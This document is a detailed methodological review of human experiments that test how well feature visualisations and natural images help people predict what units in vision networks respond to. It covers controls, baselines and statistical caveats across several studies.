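People did about as well with a single photograph (73% correct) as with nine strong and nine weak visualisations together (72%). Going from the smallest scheme to the largest raised accuracy by 18 percentage points with photographs but by only 8 with visualisations. The gap between them therefore widened by 10 points, give or take about 8 if the four accuracies were independent, so the widening is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

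The odds ratio compares conditions by the number of right answers per wrong answer. In the second experiment, people gave about 10 right answers for each wrong one with 9+9 natural references, and about 2.6 with synthetic references. The ratio accounts for accuracies near 100% having little room to differ. The gap also widens on this scale as references are added, so the choice of measure doesn't explain why extra photographs look more useful than extra visualisations.

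The researchers describe the 9+9 result as a replication. The same type of image did better in both experiments, but accuracy with synthetic references was 10 points lower than in the first, which is more than chance would readily explain. The units were partly different, and the nine especially clear ones made up a fifth of the first sample, but even if people scored 10 points higher on them, that would account for only about 2 points of the drop. The lowest and highest modules, which had seemed slightly harder, also had more weight in the second experiment. Participants may also have had less time to get used to each type of reference, with 20 trials for each instead of 45.

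None of this clearly explains why accuracy with photographs hardly changed. The size of the gap therefore seems to depend on details of the study, although a crowdsourced replication by Zimmermann and colleagues also found a 19-point gap.

### Experts, lay people and individual units

Borowski and colleagues had expected experts to do better than lay people, but found no significant difference (p = 0.44). The advantage of natural images also did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.53). This suggests that later studies can recruit lay people, who are much easier to find.

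However, "expert" mostly meant someone who knew about neural networks. Only three of the ten experts had used feature visualisations, six had read or heard about them, and one knew about neural networks but not the visualisations. The three subgroups showed no consistent pattern. With synthetic references, accuracy decreased with expertise in the first experiment but increased with it in the second. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who have spent years interpreting these images, and its groups of ten and 13 may have been too small to detect a difference of several points.

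The small advantage of clear units over random ones was not significant for natural references (p = 0.59) or synthetic references (p = 0.18) alone, but it was significant when the researchers combined the two (p = 0.035). They conclude that any effect is small, which is a better reading than no effect. Most of the clear units came from the examples that Olah and colleagues had published, so those examples probably make the method look a little better than it is.

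The averages also hide units for which the result reverses. Four of the ten participants judged one unit correctly with natural references and nine did with synthetic ones, while another unit had the opposite scores. Some units seem hard to understand from photographs. With only ten answers per unit, a few extreme scores are likely among 45 units, but if every unit had been equally easy with natural references, at 92%, the chance of any unit scoring four or lower would be about 1 in 500.

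The researchers examined the images to find out why some units were easier than others. Easy units tended to respond to clear object parts or shapes, such as dogs as opposed to humans. Hard units had varied reference images, or responded to features that match no ordinary concept or to very small details such as eyes. In one early unit, the difference seemed to be between horizontal and vertical stripes, which were clear in the photographs but surprisingly unclear in the visualisations. The researchers were often surprised when participants got a trial right, and didn't know how the participants had done it.

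### The intuitiveness slider

Before the main task, participants saw strongly activating synthetic and natural images side by side for each of three units. They rated how well the synthetic images explained the natural ones on a slider from −100 (not intuitive) to +100 (intuitive). The units came from the published examples of clear units, one each from a low, a middle and a high layer.

The average rating was about neutral, and ratings varied widely between participants. This is a poor result for units picked for their clarity, and randomly chosen units might have scored lower. Yet people predicted activations well above chance with the same kind of visualisation, so they can apparently use these images without finding them intuitive. In conversations afterwards, a few participants called the visualisations exhausting, and four said their first gut feeling was more reliable than further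 thought.

In the second experiment, participants rated the same three units again at the end. The average rating rose slightly, but the increase was significant only for the unit from the middle layer (p < 0.001). No group rated the units twice without doing the task in between, so the rise could come from practice with visualisations or from seeing the same pictures again. Participants never rated natural images as an explanation, so the counterbalancing of the main task doesn't apply to the slider ratings, and they can't show which type of reference people found more intuitive. Confidence and reaction time are better for that comparison because the researchers recorded them in every condition.

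### Catch trials and repeated trials

In a catch trial, one of the query images was a copy of a reference image, so the answer was obvious. Participants missed 2 of 180 catch trials in the first experiment and 13 of 736 in the second, and the researchers excluded nobody. The low miss rates are good evidence that people paid attention until the end, but not that they understood the units, since anyone can spot a duplicate.

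At the end of the first experiment, the researchers repeated six trials from each of the three conditions to check whether people answered consistently. The paper describes these trials in one place as randomly chosen, but elsewhere as the three with the highest confidence and the three with the lowest. People's answers were highly consistent when they saw either type of reference and moderately consistent when they saw none.

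Many participants remembered the trials, and they had seen the correct answers the first time. High consistency may therefore reflect memory as well as stable judgement. Accuracy improved most in the condition without references, where nothing on the screen helps with the choice. People may have remembered the answer, or learned about the unit from references they saw in between. With only 60 repeated answers per condition, chance could also have contributed, but the improvement suggests that earlier trials can affect later ones.

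### What could have favoured one type of image

The same units appeared in every condition, so participants could have applied what they learned about a unit from one type of reference image to the other. Borowski and colleagues reduced this risk by showing new query images each time and by using separate units for practice. Participants may also not have recognised a unit when it reappeared, because its synthetic and natural images can look very different.

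If knowledge of a unit did carry over from one image type to the other, it probably helped synthetic images more. Suppose that seeing a unit with natural images first adds 6 points when it returns with synthetic ones, and that the reverse order adds only 2. If the two orders are equally common, synthetic images gain 3 points on average and natural images gain 1, so the measured lead of natural images is 2 points too small. Repeating units is therefore unlikely to explain why natural images did better.

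The feedback after every trial creates a related problem. Lay participants said it helped them learn new strategies, and most people changed their approach during the session. This suits a study of the best performance people can reach, but the accuracies apply to people in training, not to someone looking at a visualisation for the first time. The feedback also identified a photograph that activates the unit, so participants left every synthetic trial with a natural example. In the second experiment, a single natural example was about as useful as a full set of visualisations. Remembering the photograph would have helped most if the unit appeared again with synthetic references or none.

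Ranked by activation among 50,000 photographs, the strongly activating query image was always between 91st and 110th, and the weakly activating one was among the bottom 20. A programming mistake had reduced the pool of strongly activating photographs from 200 to 110, but even the 110th is in the top 0.3%. The researchers acknowledge that their results may not hold for less extreme images and planned to test pairs that were more similar. Such pairs would lower accuracy in both conditions, but these experiments don't show whether the gap between them would grow or shrink.

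The synthetic reference images also usually activated a unit about ten times as much as the natural ones. The researchers tried to equalise them by stopping the optimisation once the activations matched, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything. Matching the activations would have made the comparison fairer, but people would have seen much worse visualisations.

A more serious concern is that natural references may have an advantage because the query images are also natural. On their project page, Borowski and colleagues describe the task as choosing the central image that is more similar to the strongly activating references. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, a visualisation that shows only eyes may be more accurate than nine photographs of dogs but harder to match with a query image of a whole dog.

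The researchers reply that natural query images are the right test because explanations are mainly meant to help people understand how a network behaves on natural inputs. They add that supporters of visualisations often see an advantage in synthetic images not having to look natural, and that this freedom should have helped participants if it isolated the important feature. The reply justifies the choice of query images, but it doesn't show that participants identified the feature.

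Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the result may instead arise because visualisations and photographs take different paths through the network. In that case, the visualisations would be worse evidence about the unit, even if people could read them well. The accuracies fit both this explanation and simple matching.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) uses natural images instead of visualisations because visualisations had consistently done worse in studies with people. The doctoral thesis *Toward Understanding Visual Perception in Machines with Human Psychophysics* (2022), from the University of Tübingen, where the original experiments took place, makes the more cautious claim that natural images are sometimes more useful. The caution seems right, because natural and synthetic references helped about equally when Zimmermann and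 colleagues asked people which hidden part of a photograph mattered more to a unit.

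## Controls without a visualisation

A condition without a visualisation measures how often participants choose the right query image using only the query images and common sense. They may do better than the 50% expected from guessing, because most people have some idea of what an image network is likely to respond to. If participants choose correctly 67% of the time with a visualisation and 60% without one, the visualisation has added 7 percentage points, not the 17 obtained by comparing with guessing.

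In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, participants who saw no reference images performed close to chance, because two unrelated photographs reveal little about which one activates an unknown unit more strongly. In other tasks, the query images reveal much more about the answer.

### Hiding part of a photograph

Zimmermann and colleagues designed their 2021 experiment after reviewers and audiences commented on a study by Borowski and colleagues, who were largely the same team. Supporters of feature visualisations argue that an optimised image isolates what causes a unit to respond. Someone who knows the cause should be able to predict how the unit's response changes when part of a picture is removed.

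To test this, the researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of each with a plain square 40% as wide and as high as the picture. They placed the square to keep the unit's activation as high as possible in one copy and to make it as low as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

If the unit responds to dogs' eyes, for example, one square might cover the dog's face and the other some grass. A participant who has learned from the references that the unit responds to eyes will choose the copy with the visible face, but so will a participant who knows nothing about the unit and assumes that the dog matters more than the grass.

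There were five conditions:

| Condition | Reference images |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | Nine visualisations made with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method |
| Natural | Nine strongly activating photographs |
| Mixed | Five photographs and four visualisations |
| Blurred | The photographs from the natural condition, blurred except for the patch that matters most to the unit |
| None | Nothing |

Fifty crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk took part in each condition, and each judged one photograph for each of 18 units. The units came from two branches of every module of InceptionV1, and all had been in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment. The researchers prepared ten sets of query photographs and gave each set, in the same order, to five people in every condition, so an easy photograph couldn't favour one condition.

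Each person saw only one condition. The stated reason for this between-subject design is that other researchers can add new visualisation methods later without repeating the old conditions. That saves money, but it assumes that participants recruited years later resemble those of 2021. A better argument is that people in the control condition have never seen any references, so they can't remember any.

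### Seven points above the control

People chose correctly 67 ± 4% of the time with synthetic references and 60 ± 3% with none (margins are two standard errors). Accuracy in the other three conditions was between 66% and 67%. (The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthetic references, while its results section and the project page by Zimmermann and colleagues give 67%.) Accuracy was significantly lower without references than in every other condition, but it did not differ significantly among the four kinds of reference.

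The benefit of the visualisations is therefore about 7 points. Both accuracies are uncertain, so the margin for the difference is $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$ points, and the true benefit could plausibly be from 2 to 12 points. A similar calculation puts the difference between synthetic and natural references at roughly zero, with a margin of 5 or 6 points. The study rules out a large advantage for either type of reference, but not a modest one.

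In the blurred condition, participants were shown which part of each reference photograph mattered most, but surprisingly they did no better than with whole photographs. Perhaps the hard part of this task is judging which square hides more of the important feature in a new picture, rather than finding that feature in the references.

Similar scores in every condition might also mean that the crowdworkers weren't trying. The researchers excluded anyone who failed one of five checks, which they had fixed before collecting the data:

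- Participants had to get a whole block of four practice trials right within five attempts.
- They had to answer at least two of three very easy catch trials correctly.
- They could not choose the same side every time.
- They had to spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions.
- They had to take between 90 seconds and 15 minutes overall.

In total, 323 people took part, which implies that about 70 failed. Those who passed took roughly 4 to 9 seconds per trial and took longer when they had references.

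The control group had shorter minimum times and did not have to pass the practice trials, which have no obvious right answer without references. The practice rule removed people who struggled with the task only from the four conditions with references, so the 7-point benefit may be slightly overestimated. The control job also took about half as long and paid $0.70 instead of $1.95, which may have attracted different people.

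The two first authors also answered all 180 trials in every condition and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers. They treat their scores as an upper limit on human performance. They used a crossover for two of the conditions, with one author seeing the synthetic references before the natural ones and the other doing the reverse. The remaining conditions had a fixed order, with no references first and the mixed and blurred references last. By then both authors had seen the same photographs several times, so their scores in the last two conditions may partly reflect memory.

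### Rules of thumb that ignore the references

The researchers also calculated how well someone would do by following a simple rule:

| Rule | Choose the copy whose square covers |
|---|---|
| Centre | A spot further from the middle |
| Object | Less of the main object |
| Variance | The patch with less contrast, such as plain sky |
| Saliency | The patch that people are less likely to look at, according to a model of eye movements |

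The object and variance rules can be applied without knowing which unit the question is about. Both reached 63%, 3 points more than people scored without references and only 4 points less than people scored with visualisations.

For the object rule, three of the authors marked the main object in each picture. In 58 of the 180 trials they found no clear main object, and the researchers replaced their choices with coin flips. The 63% is the average of their three scores. With a majority vote instead, the rule scored 70%, higher than any group of crowdworkers with any references. The comparison is a little unfair, because a vote removes individual slips and each crowdworker answered alone. It still shows how much of this task a person can solve without an explanation.

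The crowdworkers' answers also resembled the saliency rule more than any other rule the researchers could compare trial by trial. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. If chance agreement is 50% and two people agree on 70% of trials, kappa is $(0.7 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.4$. Average kappas in the study reached about 0.4, so people shared some strategy but often disagreed. They were least consistent with one another when they had only synthetic references.

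These rules make even the 7 points harder to interpret. Without references, participants had only the word "favoured" to guide them. A few reference images of birds and dogs might suggest that the machine favours objects, which would help with every unit, including those whose references the participant has misunderstood. The control shows that the references helped, but not that they helped by explaining the particular unit.

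### Why photographs lost their advantage

Natural references clearly beat synthetic ones in Borowski and colleagues' experiments, but the two were about equal in Zimmermann and colleagues' study. The task, the design and the setting had all changed, so any of them could explain the difference. Zimmermann and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem and repeated the earlier task online, again with a separate group of people for each type of reference.

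The researchers chose the number of participants with a power analysis, which estimates how often a study of a given size would detect a real effect. They simulated many datasets with an assumed effect and assumed variation between people, ran the planned test on each, and counted the significant results. They wanted an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one in the laboratory, and assumed that crowdworkers would give noisier answers. The analysis gave 130 people per condition, 260 in total. Each person judged nine units, and in each condition 13 people worked through the trials of each of the ten laboratory participants.

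Accuracy was 84 ± 3% with natural references and 65 ± 3% with synthetic ones. The three experiments compare as follows:

| | Laboratory | Online repeat | Hidden squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query images | Two different photographs | Two different photographs | Two copies of one photograph |
| Each person sees | Both types of reference | One type | One type |
| Setting | Laboratory | Mechanical Turk | Mechanical Turk |
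| Lead of natural references | 10 points | 19 points | About 0 |

The online repeat shares its design and setting with the hidden-squares experiment, but it still has a large gap. Neither the crowdworkers nor the between-subject design can therefore explain why the gap disappeared. The setting may have affected the scores in other ways, since accuracy with synthetic references was 17 points lower than in the laboratory and accuracy with natural ones only 8 points lower. (The repeat used only nine of the original 45 units, which could account for some of this.)

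The remaining explanation is the difference in task. A likely reason is that both query images in the hidden-squares experiment are copies of the same photograph. They resemble the references almost equally, so participants can no longer choose just by matching photographs with photographs. The experiment also showed only strongly activating references, but this is unlikely to be the reason, because photographs had also done better in the laboratory when participants saw no weakly activating images.

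The new task also leaves much less room for differences. Even the authors scored at most about 73%, so the useful range runs from 60% in the control to 73%, or 13 points. In the online repeat, the natural references' lead of 19 points was 38% of the range between guessing and a perfect score. The same share of 13 points is 5 points, about the margin of error. Photographs may have kept an advantage too small to detect with 50 people per condition.

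Neither explanation favours visualisations. The hidden-squares task was supposed to suit them, because an optimised image might separate features that occur together in photographs. If visualisations have this advantage, it was too small to detect.

Performance varied far more between units than between conditions. People did well on a few units with almost any references, and were near chance on many others. They tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. The square had a fixed size and shape, so it could not always cover a feature neatly, and some trials may have been nearly impossible however good the explanation was.

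### MACO against the same control

The visualisations in that experiment came from a 2017 method that often fails on larger networks. To address this, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) introduced MACO in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They tested it with a similar task in the 174-person experiment that *Sparks of Explainability* also describes.

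The researchers first had to fix the control condition. In a pilot with 42 people, they placed the squares as Zimmermann and colleagues had done, and participants without any visualisation were right 83% of the time. The study used class units, such as "llama" or "broccoli", and the square that reduced a unit's activation least often covered only background. Participants could easily tell that hiding the llama mattered more than hiding the sky. With the control at 83%, even a perfect visualisation could raise accuracy by only 17 percentage points.

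For the main study, Fel and colleagues left one square where it reduced the activation most, but put the other on a different object or on another part of the same object. They recruited 191 people through Prolific in September 2023 and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group saw visualisations made with the 2017 method, two saw MACO visualisations, and the control group saw none. For one of the MACO groups, a transparency mask hid the parts of the image that had mattered little during optimisation.

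Each participant judged 19 classes in each of three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, ViT), 57 trials in total. No participant saw the same photograph twice, and the researchers randomised which photograph went with which network.

They used a mixed model to estimate the log odds of a correct choice. The differences in log odds from the control group are below, with the accuracy each would imply if the control group had scored 60%. The value for the 2017 method follows from the published differences between the other groups.

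| Visualisation | Log odds above control | Accuracy if control is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 0.26 | 66% |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | 75% |
| MACO without mask | 0.92 | 79% |

Both versions of MACO beat the control and the 2017 method by statistically significant margins. The mask made no significant difference. Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper models and that the 2017 method does not.

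The conclusion about MACO is well supported for these 19 classes, but the conclusion about the 2017 method is too strong. Its benefit has a standard error of about 0.13, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.5. The benefit would be just significant if it were the only comparison, but it is not significant after the researchers' correction for comparing all pairs of groups. Zimmermann and colleagues found a rise from 60% to 67%, which is a log odds difference of 0.30. The two studies therefore found almost the same benefit from the 2017 method, although one reports that it helps a little and the other that it doesn't help.

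Fel and colleagues also report that ViT was the hardest network to interpret. But their preferred model contains no interaction between network and visualisation, which means that it estimates the same gap between networks in the control group as in the others. The people in the control group had seen nothing that could help them interpret ViT. The gap may thus say more about where the squares fell in ViT's query images than about its visualisations. (The model with an interaction fitted almost equally well, so the data don't settle this.)

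Another weakness is the exclusion of 17 participants who scored significantly below chance, which means about 21 or fewer correct answers out of 57. If all 191 participants had been guessing, only about six would have scored that low, so most of the 17 were probably applying a wrong rule consistently. Scores in the control group should reflect participants' wrong assumptions about what the network prefers. If many of the 17 were in the control group, excluding them raised its accuracy and made the visualisations look less helpful than they were.

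The study also had no group that saw natural reference images, so it shows that MACO is better than no visualisation and better than the older method, but not that it is better than a few photographs. Because every unit stood for a known class, a participant who recognised a llama in the visualisation only had to keep the llama visible, and the word "llama" alone might have helped just as much.

### A plain alternative as the control

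People who want to understand a network can usually feed it pictures and look at its outputs, so they rarely have to rely on common sense alone. Twitter's users discovered in this way that its image-cropping algorithm favoured white people over people of colour. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) therefore compared two explanation methods with a plain grid of pictures. Neither method was a feature visualisation, but the same kind of control is relevant to studies of feature visualisations.

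The Two4Two dataset contains two kinds of abstract animal built from blocks. The animals differ in leg position, but the researchers also distributed colour and block shape unequally between the two kinds, and checked that the trained network's output depended on both. Background and posture were irrelevant. Participants looked at an explanation and judged whether each of these five attributes was relevant to the network, and the researchers knew the right answers because they had built the data themselves.

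The control group saw a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by how sure the network was that each showed one animal or the other. A second group saw counterfactuals, pictures altered step by step so that the network's answer changes. A third saw concepts, rows of example pictures with highlighted regions that correspond to a pattern inside the network. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and tests, publishing them before collecting data. They expected the counterfactuals to do better than the grid and the concepts to do worse.

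A preliminary study with 50 people had checked that the grid left room for improvement. Only 49% of the 43 participants in the analysis recognised that colour was relevant, compared with 86% for leg position. The main study collected 240 responses and analysed 192:

| | Grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |
| Leg position | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
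| Colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |

The counterfactuals add 3.7 points over the grid, which is not significant (p = 0.44), but would appear to add more than 34 points if compared only with guessing. Participants shown the concepts did worse than guessing, so the concepts seem to have misled them. Participants complained, for example, that the highlighting often covered the whole animal and didn't show whether its colour or its shape mattered.

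Although the totals for the grid and the counterfactuals were similar, counterfactuals helped people notice the leg position and the colour, but led more of them to believe that the background was relevant. These comparisons were not preregistered. The background colour of the altered pictures did change slightly, by an average of 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. Twenty-one participants wrote that they had noticed this, and 12 of them took it as evidence that the background mattered.

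The exclusions make the counterfactuals' small lead even less certain. Two annotators read the written answers and removed people who had seriously misunderstood the instructions. This removed 9 of 80 people from the grid group, 18 from the counterfactuals group and 21 from the concepts group. People confused by an explanation are likely to write confused answers, so the rule may have removed some people for whom the explanation didn't work. If everyone excluded had scored 50%, the grid group would have averaged 77.3% and the counterfactuals group 76.7%.

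### Studies since 2023

These three experiments tested older networks and methods, and newer visualisations are clearer. But a newer study can still be hard to interpret if it has no control. When Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL in 2025, they followed the protocol of the MACO study but reported no group without images. Comparing VITAL with other methods doesn't require a control, but measuring how much each method helps does. If people without images had reached 83%, as in Fel and colleagues' pilot, the 2017 method's 90.5% on class units would be a gain of 7 or 8 points, not 40.

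A control without an explanation would also be useful for tasks where people don't choose between two pictures. In the pointing task of Colin and colleagues (2026), a group that clicked on new photographs without seeing an explanation would show how much of each model's score comes from people clicking on the main object. The amount could differ between networks, as the baselines did in Colin and colleagues' forced-choice control.

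## Controls with uninformative images

Removing the visualisation also changes how the task looks and how much work it takes. A participant who sees only two query images has less to study, finishes sooner and may not try as hard. The control job in the hidden-squares experiment was shorter and lower-paid, so its participants may have made less effort.

A placebo control in a visualisation study replaces the reference images with ones that reveal almost nothing about the unit, much as a drug trial uses a pill without the active ingredient. Participants in both conditions see the same layout, instructions and number of images, so a difference in accuracy should come from what the images show.

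Researchers can also replace only part of an explanation with uninformative images. If they replace only the strong references in a forced-choice trial, accuracy measures how well people do using the weak references, the query images and common sense. Colin and colleagues ran this control on two networks from an earlier comparison, and the result changed which network looked easier to interpret.

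### A comparison of nine networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel published the earlier comparison in 2023 as *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They wanted to know whether larger networks and larger training sets produce units that people understand better. There were reasons to expect this. A larger network has more neurons, so fewer features should have to share one, and earlier work had found that networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. The nine networks differed in several ways:

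| What varies | Networks |
|---|---|
| Size | From GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Width and depth | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Building blocks | ViT-B, ConvNeXt-B |
| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B, with about 1 million images or with pre-training on 400 million |
| Resistance to manipulated images | ResNet-50, with and without special training |

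The researchers drew 84 units from each network. They picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, so that the later layers, which usually have more units, would not dominate the sample. Crowdworkers did the same forced-choice task as in Borowski and colleagues' laboratory, with nine strong and nine weak references. For each network and type of reference, 63 people passed the quality checks and judged 40 units each, which gives 30 answers per unit. Nobody could take part twice, so comparing two networks also means comparing different groups of people.

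With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network, and most of the differences between networks were not significant. People scored lower on ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, the newest designs, than on GoogLeNet, the oldest. Feature visualisations were less helpful than photographs for all seven networks tested with them. The researchers left out the two vision transformers because they didn't trust the available method for visualising those networks' units. The special training made ResNet-50's visualisations more useful, but they still helped much less than photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that scale does not make single units easier to understand.

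They assumed that someone who understands nothing about a unit would score 50%, whatever the network. They also chose the number of units to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. A lead of 3 points was therefore not a firm basis for ranking two networks, even if the 50% baseline was right.

### Accuracy with mid-ranked images

To check the baseline, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones ranked around 25,000th of 50,000 by activation, but kept the weak references. For a unit that responds to feathers, participants might see a bus, a lampshade and a beach instead of birds.

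For ResNet-50, 62 people gave 2,480 answers and got 60.0% right (95% confidence interval: 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, 46 people gave 1,840 answers and got 53.6% right. Elimination probably explains why both scores were above chance.

General assumptions about what networks prefer may also have contributed. A third group that judged the same query images without references would show how much. Borowski and colleagues' participants performed close to chance without references, which suggests that elimination matters more, but they judged units of a different network.

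The two baselines differ by 6.4 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points if all the answers are independent. The answers are not independent, because each person gave 40, but the margin would have to double before the difference could plausibly be zero. So elimination probably works better for ResNet-50 than for ViT-B/32. The reason is unclear, but perhaps the images that barely activate a ResNet-50 unit more often belong to one recognisable category.

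### Two ways to correct the scores

The raw scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's baseline, which leaves 23.0 points for ResNet-50 and 26.4 for ViT-B/32, so ViT-B/32 moves ahead. (They give its gain as 27 points.)

Subtraction favours the network with the lower baseline, because that network has more room to improve. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points and ViT-B/32 could gain 46.4. Dividing each gain by the available room corrects for this, although Colin and colleagues do not do so. Suppose people understand the unit in a share $k$ of trials and always answer those correctly. In the rest, they fall back on whatever produced the baseline $b$. Their accuracy $a$ is then

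$$a = k + (1 - k)\,b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

For ResNet-50 this gives 23.0/40, or 57.5%, and for ViT-B/32 it gives 26.4/46.4, or 56.9%. The table adds two other calculations, one that keeps the 50% baseline and one that uses odds ratios:

| Measure | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 83% | 80% | ResNet-50 |
| Share understood, if the baseline is 50% | 66% | 60% | ResNet-50 |
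| Gain over the measured baseline | 23.0 points | 26.4 points | ViT-B/32 |
| Share understood, with the measured baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% | Nearly tied |
| Odds ratio against the measured baseline | 3.3 | 3.5 | Nearly tied |

By the same formula, if people understood the units of both networks 57% of the time, the different baselines alone would produce raw scores of 82.8% for ResNet-50 and 80.0% for ViT-B/32, almost exactly the published ones. ResNet-50's lead in the raw scores and ViT-B/32's lead after subtraction could both result from elimination.

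Sampling error is also too large to rank the networks. If both raw scores have a margin of error of 2 points, ViT-B/32's lead after subtraction is 3.4 points, give or take about 4. The difference between the two shares is 0.6 points, give or take about 7. Detecting a 3.4-point lead with 80% probability would take roughly 5,400 answers for each of the four scores, or about 135 people per score at 40 trials each, and more if each person's answers tend to be similar.

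The reversal is good evidence that a lead of a few points in this task can come from the baseline, but it does little to show that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable network.

The broader conclusion about scale is harder to overturn. When people understand 57% of trials, a difference in baselines changes raw accuracy by only 43% of that difference. Two networks' baselines would therefore have to differ by about 23 points to hide a 10-point difference between the networks, and the two measured baselines differ by 6.4 points. Colin and colleagues did not measure the other seven baselines, so differences in those could still hide smaller effects of scale.

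Elimination may also explain a little of the drop in accuracy when Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder. In a follow-up with two of the networks, they took query images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation instead of the very top, and used similarly less extreme images at the weak end. Even the smallest change sharply lowered accuracy with photographs, and the harder task brought accuracy with visualisations close to chance. The researchers conclude that people understand little of a unit's overall behaviour.

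A milder weak query image probably resembles the weak references less, which makes it harder to rule out. But if ResNet-50's baseline fell from 60% to 50%, accuracy with photographs would drop by only about 4 points, so most of the decline must have another cause.

### Choosing the placebo

A mid-ranked set can bias the measured baseline in either direction. If four of the nine photographs show animals, some participants will look for an animal in the query images. That adds noise and pulls accuracy towards 50%, so the baseline would be lower than what elimination can achieve. But participants who notice that one side of the screen makes no sense may study the weak references more closely than they would in an ordinary trial, which would make the baseline too high. Feedback after each answer would strengthen this second effect, because participants would learn that elimination works.

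The raw scores and the baselines came from different experiments with different participants. If the participants in the later, baseline experiment were weaker on both networks, the ranking would hardly change, but both corrected scores would be too high. Randomly assigning people to real or mid-ranked references within one experiment avoids this bias.

A placebo is a riskier choice for condition B in an AB/BA design. Participants who begin with informative references will notice when the references stop making sense, and may give up. Those who begin with the placebo may learn to rely on elimination and keep doing so in the second block. Mixing a few placebo trials in with the ordinary ones keeps expectations more equal, but each person then gives only a few baseline answers.

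Mid-ranked photographs are an obvious placebo for natural references but not for feature visualisations. One substitute is the visualisation of a different unit, which has the same odd colours and repeated patterns but can mislead people. Suppose participants score 80% with the right visualisation and would score 60% with an uninformative one, but score only 50% with the wrong one because it sometimes points to the wrong query image. The benefit would then look like 30 points instead of 20. Another option is to cut the visualisation into small squares and shuffle them, which keeps the colours and fine texture but destroys the shapes. This would be a poor placebo for a unit that responds to texture, since much of the information would remain.

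A placebo for each type of reference would also help explain why photographs do better than visualisations. In the nine-network study, the weak references in the visualisation condition were synthetic too. If people can't tell what those images show, they can't use them to reject a query image, so part of the photographs' advantage could come from easier elimination. Easier elimination can't explain the whole advantage, because Borowski and colleagues found a 9-point lead for photographs even with a single strongly activating image and no weak ones.

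### Making elimination harder

Researchers can choose weak references to make elimination less useful, instead of measuring it. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) did this in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, which tested whether people understand learned directions better than single neurons. They recruited 481 people for three online experiments, and 392 completed the task successfully. Each person did 40 trials with either neurons or directions. All the references were photographs, so the results concern the units and not a visualisation method.

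The directions came from non-negative matrix factorisation, which has a similar purpose to a sparse autoencoder. For each of 80 neurons per network, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated it most. They then approximated the activations of the neuron's whole layer as combinations of ten directions:

$$A \approx Z D^{\top}$$

Each row of $A$ holds the layer's activations for one input, $D$ holds the ten directions, and $Z$ records how much of each direction each input contains. The entries of $Z$ and $D$ cannot be negative, so directions can only add to one another. The researchers kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 photographs. If a neuron responds to both animal faces and car bodies, this direction might capture only the faces.

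The first experiment used the standard task with ResNet-50. The second made elimination harder by matching the categories on the two sides. The researchers looked up the labels of the strong references and searched the 400 least activating photographs for images with the same labels. If they found too few, they moved to a broader category, for example from a breed of dog to dogs in general. Within four rounds they had matched every unit but one, which they dropped. The third experiment repeated this with VGG16, an older network.

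| Experiment | Directions | Neurons | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: ResNet-50, standard task | 83.5 ± 1.4% | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 4.7 points |
| 2: ResNet-50, matched categories | 85.1 ± 1.4% | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 8.9 points |
| 3: VGG16, matched categories | 81.5 ± 1.5% | 77.1 ± 1.6% | 4.4 points |

People did significantly better with directions in all three experiments. Matching the categories widened the gap on ResNet-50 by 4.2 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Accuracy with neurons fell, while accuracy with directions rose by no more than chance would explain. This fits the idea that people use elimination mainly when they can't find a common pattern in the strong references. In the standard task, elimination may have made the neurons look easier to understand than they were.

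Colin and colleagues looked through the matched trials and judged that the matching had only partly solved the problem. They ran no mid-ranked control on these trials, so the remaining baseline is unknown and could still differ between neurons and directions, or between the two networks.

Part of the directions' advantage may come from how the researchers chose them. A direction that captures only faces is easier to recognise than a neuron that responds to faces and cars, but it doesn't explain the neuron's response to cars. The researchers checked that the directions weren't trivial fragments. Changing a direction affected ResNet-50's output about as much as changing the matching neuron did, and affected VGG16's output slightly more. They recommend next testing directions learned from a whole layer, instead of from the photographs that most activate one neuron.

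The comparison between the two networks also depended on whether the units were neurons or directions. ResNet-50 and VGG16 were about equal with neurons (76.2% and 77.1%), but ResNet-50 led by 3.6 percentage points with directions. The p-value for that lead, 0.016, corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. The test compares participants and doesn't account for which units were chosen, so the lead is less certain for each network as a whole than for the 80 units that people saw.

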